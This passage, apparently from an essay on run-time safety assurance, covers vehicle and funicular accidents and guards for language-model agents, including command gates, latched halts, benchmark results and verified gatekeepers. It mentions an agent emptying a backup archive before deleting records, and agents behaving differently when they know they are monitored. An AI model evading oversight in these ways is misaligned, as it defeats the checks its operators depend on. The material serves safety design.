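or about 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

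The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own computer was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and nobody had designed a way to decide between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its braking system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

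That left the operator as the only backup, and she was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Learned perception was involved, since the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but engineers had chosen to include the delay and switch off automatic braking.

The stopping formula would have exposed the problem. A one-second suppression belongs in the delay τ, which makes the last moment to act

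19.2 × 1 + 26.4 = 45.6 metres,

or about 2.4 seconds before impact. Engineers could have compared this figure with how early the software recognised pedestrians in recorded drives.

Staff may also disable a purely mechanical safeguard if it keeps activating when nothing is wrong. On 23 May 2021, the haulage cable of the Stresa–Mottarone cable car in Italy snapped near the summit. Staff had blocked the emergency brake because of such false activations, and 14 people died.

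### A corrective action that harms

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

After a collision, one of the fallbacks for Cruise's driverless cars was to pull over and clear the traffic lane. Exponent, an engineering firm hired through Cruise's outside lawyers, found that one car had mistaken a collision with a pedestrian for an impact on its side. A camera had recorded the pedestrian's legs, but the software failed to keep track of her. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, telling the US road-safety regulator that the collision-detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

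Learned perception contributed to the pedestrian's injuries by failing to locate her. But the error was so harmful because Cruise's designers had decided that a car should move after a collision it classified as minor.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a measure against one hazard brings hazards of its own, as when a fire-suppression system fails. Designers therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis after adding a recovery action. If that action is pulling over, the analysis would start with what must be true before the car moves, including that nobody is underneath it. If the car can't confirm this, the designers have to decide whether it is worse to move when someone is underneath or to stay put when nobody is.

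Suppose a car left standing in its lane has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious second crash before help arrives, and pulling over removes this risk. If dragging a person trapped under the car is as bad as a second crash, pulling over is better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 5,000. After a collision on a city street with something the car can't identify, few engineers would claim to know that the chance is that low. The recall's remedy was software that kept the car stationary in such cases.

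### A backup too weak for its job

The Glória funicular in Lisbon has two cars on a steep street, joined by a cable that runs round a large wheel at the top. The cars balance each other, so the motors and brakes normally handle only the difference in their loads. *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), from Portugal's air and rail accident investigation body, GPIAAF, describes the emergency design. If the cable fails, a device at the wheel detects the lost load and cuts the electricity, which should make the compressed-air brakes on both cars close at full force. A mechanism on each car should also apply these brakes when the cable stops pulling.

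On 3 September 2025, the cable failed at its attachment to the upper car about six metres into a trip. The device at the wheel cut the power as intended, and the driver quickly applied both the air brake and a hand brake. The car still ran away, derailed on a bend about 170 metres from its starting point and crashed into a building. Sixteen people died. Within three days, GPIAAF had found that the brakes could not stop a moving car unless the cable balanced the cars' empty weight, so they could not serve as a backup if the cable failed.

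Unlike an elevator's clamps, which don't rely on the cables, the cars' brakes relied on the cable to balance most of the weight. Each car weighs about 14 tonnes empty and carries up to 42 passengers and a driver. At 70 kilograms a person, a full car opposite an empty one leaves an imbalance of about 3 tonnes, but without the cable, the full car's brakes have to hold all 17 tonnes. On the day of the accident, 27 people were in the upper car and 33 in the lower, according to O Cidadão's *Cabo do elevador da Glória reprovado no relatório preliminar do acidente* (2025). The imbalance was only about 0.4 tonnes with the cable intact, but the upper car's brakes had to hold nearly 16 tonnes once the cable failed.

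The investigators first estimated the speed of the first impact at about 60 km/h. In their preliminary report, in October 2025, they lowered this to between 41 and 49 km/h and placed the impact 20 seconds after the car began to move. The line drops 45 metres over its 276-metre length, so a car with no brakes or friction would have reached about 80 km/h by the bend. The brakes may have slowed the car somewhat, but friction and the derailment also slowed it.

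Accounts of the brakes still conflict. The German broadcaster DW reported that the power cut stopped the air brake from working, but according to the investigators' first note, a power cut applies that brake. The BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* reports that the emergency brake did not work properly and that nobody had ever tested it. Portugal's prosecutors, in Ministério Público's *Descarrilamento do elevador da Glória. Ponto de situação do inquérito*, listed tests of the brakes' grip and of how the electrical system affects them, and expected the work to finish in November 2026. The investigators have postponed their final report from September 2026 to the end of March 2027, according to Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026). The finding that the brakes were too weak is therefore provisional, but nothing published since has contradicted it.

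The cause of the cable's failure is less certain. The cable was not certified for carrying people and was unsuitable for use with the swivels at its ends. But identical cables had lasted 601 days on the same line without incident, and this one broke after 337. The investigators could not say whether the type of cable contributed to the failure, but they were certain that other factors did.

The funicular had no learned component. Its brakes needed to be tested with the cable disconnected and the car secured by other means, to see whether they could hold the car and then stop it from normal speed with a full load. A calculation like the one above could have come first. No outside authority could demand the test or the calculation, because Lisbon's historic funiculars were exempt from the supervision that covers other cable-driven transport. Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*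 quotes the investigators as saying that in other European countries, national or regional authorities inspect such systems periodically.

### Many fallbacks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power. Traffic lights failed, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

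California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the stoppages. The following explanation comes from Waymo's own account three days later, which is weaker evidence than an independent investigation. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it's safe to proceed. On the day of the stoppages, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that some waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

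An invented fleet shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 800 cars share 40 remote staff, and that each request takes half a minute, so the staff can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day each moving car asks once every 40 minutes. That makes about 20 requests a minute, and only about ten cars are stopped at any moment. In a power cut, each moving car asks once every T minutes. Once the staff are fully occupied, the number of moving cars settles where requests match answers:

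moving cars / T = 80, so moving cars = 80T.

| Each moving car asks every | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 640 | 160 | 2 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 320 | 480 | 6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 160 | 640 | 8 minutes |

Each stop might be safe on its own, but hundreds of cars stopped at once can block buses and fire engines and trap the cars that are still moving.

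Waymo's driving software relies heavily on learned components, but the stoppages could happen without any of those components making a mistake. The cars were following a cautious rule that worked when few of them needed help at once. Engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet during a traffic-light outage in one district, with the real number of remote staff, to expose the problem. Waymo's fix was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

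### Did these systems break the technique's own rules?

Defenders of run-time assurance can reply that most of these systems ignored its rules on independence and verification, so their failures count against the designers and not the technique. The principle behind those rules, as Bloomfield and Rushby set it out, is that engineers should keep the parts that prevent harm small, separate from the parts that do the ordinary work, and protected from faults elsewhere.

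The reply is fair only if an assessor could have identified the broken rule before the accident. Otherwise defenders could blame any failure on a broken rule, and no accident could count as evidence against the technique.

The defenders are largely right about the 737 MAX. MCAS acted on unchecked data from one sensor, and the aviation standard for safeguards, which did not cover this use until later, would have required a check on that data. But the standard also bases the required quality of a safeguard on the harm its failure could do, and Boeing had underestimated that harm. A team that made the same mistake could follow the standard and still build a weak safeguard.

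Uber's safeguard lacked independence. The emergency logic relied on the same perception as the rest of the driving software, and Uber had switched off the one separate system. But Uber also delayed the braking to reduce false alarms, and run-time assurance itself requires a low rate of false alarms. Designers of any safeguard that brakes for uncertain obstacles face the same pressure.

The Glória funicular is the defenders' clearest example. Its brakes depended on the cable whose failure they were supposed to protect against, so a single break created the danger and disabled the protection. More reliable brakes at the wheel would not have prevented this common-cause failure. If the reports of untested brakes are correct, the operator also broke the rule on verification.

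The defence is weaker for Cruise. In theory, a recovery must be safe from every state in which it can start, and pulling over with a person under the car is not safe. But that requirement helps only if the designers include "person underneath" in their description of the car's state. If they had verified the pull-over against a model without that condition, the proof would have been valid but would not have prevented the injury. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying such assumptions about the surroundings is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the process.

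This reply does not work for Waymo, because nothing in Waymo's account suggests that it broke the rules on independence and verification. Those rules cover only a single machine and its safeguard. Even if every car had had a separate, fully verified monitor, stationary taxis would still have filled the streets. Run-time assurance also needs a rule for fleets that limits how many machines may need the same road space or the same staff at once.

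No learned controller in the five cases defeated a safeguard that was independent, verified and switched on. This supports the defenders, but the cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such safeguards succeed.

### Signs in tests and logs

Each kind of failure leaves different evidence beforehand.

| Failure | Test that would reveal it | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
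| Acting on false data | Give one sensor a constant error, then a sudden jump | Corrections while duplicate sensors disagree |
| Suppressed or disabled action | Replay real dangers with every delay included | Alarms that the software cancelled or delayed, and hours with a safeguard off |
| Harmful recovery | Start the recovery with people and objects touching the machine | Recoveries that began while the machine had lost track of something nearby |
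| Weak backup | Remove the part whose failure the backup covers, at full load | No record of a full-load test, or one older than the last modification |
| Many fallbacks at once | Trigger the fallback across the whole fleet | Rising peaks in simultaneous stops or requests for help |

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the day before the accident, the same sensor fault made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the crew regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. Their report to the maintenance engineers mentioned warnings about speed and altitude but left out the shaking control column and the use of the cut-off switches. The flight recorder held the whole event, but nobody examined its data before the next departure. An automatic report of every intervention, with the readings of both sensors, would have shown the engineers that the sensors disagreed by 21 degrees.

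A suppressed alarm is harder to find because the machine may behave normally afterwards, so engineers should record what the safeguard would have done as well as what it did. If a car's software suppresses 1,000 alarms and 990 prove false, the other ten are the most useful entries in the log because they show how much stopping distance the car lost while the alarm was suppressed and the danger was real.

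Peaks matter more than averages in fleet logs. In the invented fleet, remote staff handle 20 requests a minute on an ordinary day, which is a quarter of their capacity. That average doesn't show what would happen if every car asked for help within the same few minutes. Logs from a short local power cut or a large concert might, because many cars would ask at once and the operator could measure how the waiting time grew.

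Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating logging as a critical function in some systems, because investigators need the logs after a failure. The Lisbon records show how a log can mislead. The first official note described that morning's inspection as completed with nothing wrong. According to The Portugal News (2025), the preliminary report found evidence that workers had not carried out the day's inspections within the times on the log sheet. Even a careful visual inspection would have missed the damage, because inspectors could not see where the cable broke without dismantling the attachment. The broken strands showed that the damage had developed gradually, so a different test might have found it in time. RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that outside auditors found no evidence of any magnetic test of the cable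 after its installation in 2024.

The same auditors found warnings about Lisbon's other funiculars that had not led to repairs. A February 2023 report had questioned the integrity of the Lavra funicular's cable, but the line kept running until the day of the Glória accident. On the Bica funicular, someone had painted over corrosion that inspectors had recorded in 2022.

Accounts differ on whether the operator, Carris, has since acted on the investigators' advice. RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* (2026) reported in August that Carris and the transport regulator had responded to all six recommendations, partly by starting audits and reviews. In December, Executive Digest's *Carris abriu Funicular da Graça 50 dias antes de concluir auditoria* (2026) reported that safety recommendations remained unfulfilled. Carris had opened another funicular, the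 Graça, on 30 April 2026, 50 days before it finished the internal audit of that line's maintenance plan. RTP's *Nenhuma recomendação para evitar acidentes ferroviários foi cumprida, revela relatório* (2026) reported Carris's response that it had carried out all the necessary safety tests.

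## Applying the method to software agents

A software agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, send payments or change files as well as write text. The software around the model turns each request into a structured call, such as a transfer of 100 dollars to a particular account. A safeguard can check that call before the software carries it out.

*Containment Verification* (2026) places a proof at this point. It represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any call of the permitted type, then proves that the layer carrying out the calls enforces its rules for every possible call. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training, just as NASA's proof left the learned controller undefined. It also doesn't show that the model is safe, and its value depends on whether anyone can write rules that separate harmful calls from useful ones.

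### A payment, a deletion and a written answer

A safeguard on a vehicle needs a measurable danger, a model that predicts consequences, a fallback state, time to act and an independent monitor. Software agents have some of these, depending on the task.

| Element | Payment | Deleting database records | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable danger | Amount and recipient | Tables and rows affected | Rarely |
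| Model of the consequences | Good for the account balance | Very good, by trying the command on a copy | Poor, because it depends on the reader |
| Fallback state | Payment held | Database unchanged or restored | Answer withheld |
| Time to act | Until the money leaves | Until the command runs, or longer with a backup | Until someone reads it |
| Independent monitor | A separate check of the account details | A separate program that reads the database | Often another language model |

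*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might pick a colleague with the same name. A simple rule makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is on a list of family members. The rule can't detect outdated account details or a fraudster impersonating the son.

Software agents have much more time for safety checks than vehicles do. A payment, for example, can often wait until a person has checked it. Könighofer and colleagues describe a safeguard that analyses the next few steps as the agent works, with no guaranteed limit on how long the analysis takes. They consider it suitable where pausing the agent does no harm. But an agent that pauses halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both of them wrong.

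A written answer is much harder to guard. The right dose of a medicine for an adult may be dangerous for a child, and a monitor that checks only the answer has no information about who will take the medicine. Withholding every doubtful answer would be safe in a narrow sense, but it would make the agent useless for many of the questions people ask it.

Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a program that generates a mechanical part. Software can measure the part's geometry, so an untrusted model can propose designs while a checker accepts only those that meet the approved specification. The checker may reject some good designs, which slows the work but doesn't make it less safe.

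### Guards for general-purpose models

Bloomfield and Rushby extend their argument for external guards to language models. Developers train a model to suppress harmful and useless outputs, but training can't remove every fault because there are a huge number of them, each rare. Bloomfield and Rushby want model developers to provide interfaces through which application builders can attach their own checks. This makes sense because the danger of an action depends on the application. For example, deleting a database table is routine in a test system but could be disastrous in a hospital.

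It is less clear that the method will work for agents that do general office work at a computer, because it is hard to specify what counts as correct and hard to check the result. The guard will probably need AI of its own. Some tasks allow a weaker test, in which the guard runs the model several times with slightly different inputs and compares the results. For instance, if changing only an applicant's name changes a loan decision, something is wrong.

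A guard that checks for errors also misses harm from a model that works as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of research that helps someone make a biological weapon. In October 2025, they considered AI with general intelligence at or above the human level a remote prospect, and expected the defence against it to come from outside the system, through coordinated human resistance.

Their argument for external guards doesn't depend on that forecast, but more capable models make one of their conditions harder to meet. AI-based checkers must be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. If the agent already uses the best model available, the designers need to give the checker a narrower question, one it can answer more reliably than the agent can do the whole task.

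### An agent with access to a database

Suppose a shop's database holds 200,000 customer accounts, and an agent has to delete the ones nobody has used for five years. Staff expect to find about 1,500. The safeguard combines explicit rules, a staging copy and an automatic halt.

A program outside the agent checks each command against the rules. The agent may change or delete rows in two named tables. It may not delete a whole table, change anyone's permissions, or touch the backups or logs. The program also looks up every account the agent tries to delete, and rejects the command if any has an unpaid order.

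If the command passes, the safeguard tries it on a staging copy, a recent duplicate of the database with its email and payment connections switched off. It rejects any command that deletes more than 2,000 accounts. Otherwise it runs the command on the live database as a transaction, a set of changes that the database either completes or cancels in full. Because the live data may have changed since the copy was made, the safeguard repeats its checks before completing the transaction. It then keeps the deleted rows in an archive for 30 days.

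Running the command on a copy of the database predicts its effects on the data far better than a braking formula predicts a car's path on a wet road. But it doesn't predict effects outside the database. If a deletion on the live system triggers an email to the customer, restoring the data from the archive won't recall the email.

The limit on each command isn't enough, because an agent could delete every account with 100 commands that each delete 2,000. The automatic halt therefore cuts off the agent's access before its deletions exceed 3,000 in a day. It also cuts off access after three rejected commands in a row, or if the monitor stops responding. The halt is latched, which means access stays off until a person restores it.

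Suppose the agent stays within the daily limit r, and nobody notices its mistakes for T days. It can then wrongly delete at most

r × T

accounts. With r = 3,000 and T = 10, that is 30,000 accounts, all of which staff can still restore. If nobody notices for 40 days, the archive has already discarded the deletions from the first ten days, so up to 30,000 accounts are gone for good. The archive has to last longer than mistakes take to discover.

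Könighofer and colleagues warn that a safeguard may act too late if it intervenes only when the record of past actions is about to break a rule. An agent might empty the archive first and then delete the accounts. If the only rule concerned lost accounts, emptying the archive would not break it. The rule that protects backups blocks that first step while recovery is still possible.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) verifies a device similar to this halt, a circuit breaker that refuses calls after it trips. The paper uses verification tools to prove that the breaker refuses every call during a waiting period and any further calls while a trial call is in progress. The proof covers the function that the working software uses, rather than a separate formula that the code might not match.

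| What the agent does | Effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Tries to delete a whole table | A rule blocks the command |
| Gets the date wrong and selects 60,000 accounts | The trial on the copy exceeds the limit |
| Deletes 1,500 of the wrong accounts | None at first, but staff can restore the accounts for 30 days |
| Copies customers' addresses into a public report | None, because reading changes no rows |
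| Gives the manager a wrong sales figure | None |

Designers could prevent the leak of addresses by denying the agent access to them. The wrong sales figure is harder to prevent, because the safeguard has no independent measure of what the manager meant to ask. A fault in the data can also mislead the agent and the monitor at once. If the shop's software has stopped recording customers' visits, active accounts will look unused to both.

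### Tests of written rules

Wang and colleagues built a small language for rules like the one about Bob. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider or carry out a predefined action. The choice of response affects which rules can be enforced. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites a proof from 2000 that a monitor which can only stop a program enforces exactly the rules that forbid something from ever happening. A monitor that can also remove and insert actions can enforce more, such as a rule that a log entry must accompany every payment.

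Wang and colleagues tested their rules on 750 risky instructions to a coding agent, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The team reports that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe runs. Its counts give about that figure if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended fault. On inspection, the team found that 58 of the 333 flagged programs, or 17 per cent, were harmless. The agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the test gives no evidence about the rule against deletion.

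In a second test, an agent controlled a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in a category. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, a relative drop of about 7 per cent.

Both results are probably optimistic, because people wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. When a language model wrote the coding agent's rules from a tenth of the cases, those rules stopped 87.26 per cent of the risky code in the rest. Some of them protected only the files named in the examples. For the robot arm, the model's rules banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a plant.

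*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested rules on a simulated airline's booking database, which is closer to the shop example. The agent was given the airline's policy, but its tools would carry out any properly formed command, even one the policy forbade. In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. Small programs called gates checked each change against the policy and the current records.

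Four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small language model, from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the team didn't repeat that test. Enforcement improved performance here because a forbidden change usually ruined the task as well.

The team also compared each blocked command with a reference solution and counted the block as wrong if the solution included that command. The figures include a fifth gate.

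| Rule | Commands blocked | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Follow the basic-economy rules | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Keep the number of passengers fixed | 9 | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of all blocks were wrong, including nearly all of those made by the baggage gate. Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered the success rate, but removing any one of the other four raised it. Adding rules can therefore make an agent less useful even when each rule looks sensible, so designers have to audit them one at a time.

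The cancellation gate also shows why independence matters. In one task, a customer lied to get a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Agents without the gate handled this correctly at most once in 16 attempts. Agents with it succeeded all 16 times, because the gate checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's story. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed every time.

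Reddy and colleagues let a command through if a gate crashes, to avoid blocking useful work by mistake. It is safer to block the command if it could destroy data.

It's unclear how far these gains will carry over to other agents. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own gates on the same benchmark, τ²-bench, and notes that developers of enforcement systems usually propose their own tests for them. A capable agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being monitored.

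### The case for a verified gatekeeper

Rules about individual commands don't cover the wider consequences of a long plan. Some researchers therefore want a gatekeeper that lets an AI system act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components. A *world model* predicts how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. For the car approaching a wall, these would be the equations of motion, the rule about distance and the proof that the car stops in time.

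The main argument for this approach is that testing can't rule out dangerous behaviour, especially when people are trying to provoke it or conditions change. The comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. On this view, developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to provide evidence of safety comparable to that for modern bridges before using it.

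The comparison is strongest for systems whose surroundings engineers can describe as well as the loads on a bridge. An agent that negotiates contracts or advises patients affects people, whose reactions are much harder to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety. They acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and that a specification can differ substantially from what people intended.

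They suggest using several specifications or world models at once, and overestimating the possible effects where feasible. Critics can reply that overestimating has the same drawback as a reachable set that is too large. If the model can't rule out that an email will lead someone to do harm, a strict gatekeeper has to block the email. Bloomfield and Rushby's doubt that correct office work can be specified applies here too, because a verifier can't prove that an agent meets a requirement nobody has written down.

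Even with a perfect model of the computer, no gatekeeper that reads programs can approve every safe one without also approving some unsafe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows this for the case where a program is safe if it never performs a forbidden action. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs that computation and then performs the forbidden action. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A rulebook that certified every safe program and no unsafe one could therefore be used to confirm, for every endless computation, that it is endless, which no procedure can do.

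A longer rulebook doesn't remove the problem, because it always omits some safe program of about its own length. A time limit makes the question answerable, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs nearly as long as the limit. Watching a program while it runs catches every forbidden action, which favours run-time checks for rules that forbid actions. It can't always determine whether a program leaks a secret, since two outputs that agree so far may differ later.

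The theorem is limited evidence against gatekeepers because it concerns the worst case. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem came from programs designed to cause it, not typical ones. A gatekeeper can also refuse some safe programs and still be useful, as long as it approves enough of the safe programs that people need. The agent could help by writing programs that are easy to verify. For open-ended work, the missing world model is a more serious obstacle than the theorem.

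ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded an attempt to build such gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, in 2024 the programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind them. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme because it expected new general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme still aims to build mathematical tools for assurance, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. Engineers can specify exactly much of what a program or a circuit should do, so success in these fields would support using gatekeepers for technical work but would not settle the dispute about open-ended tasks.
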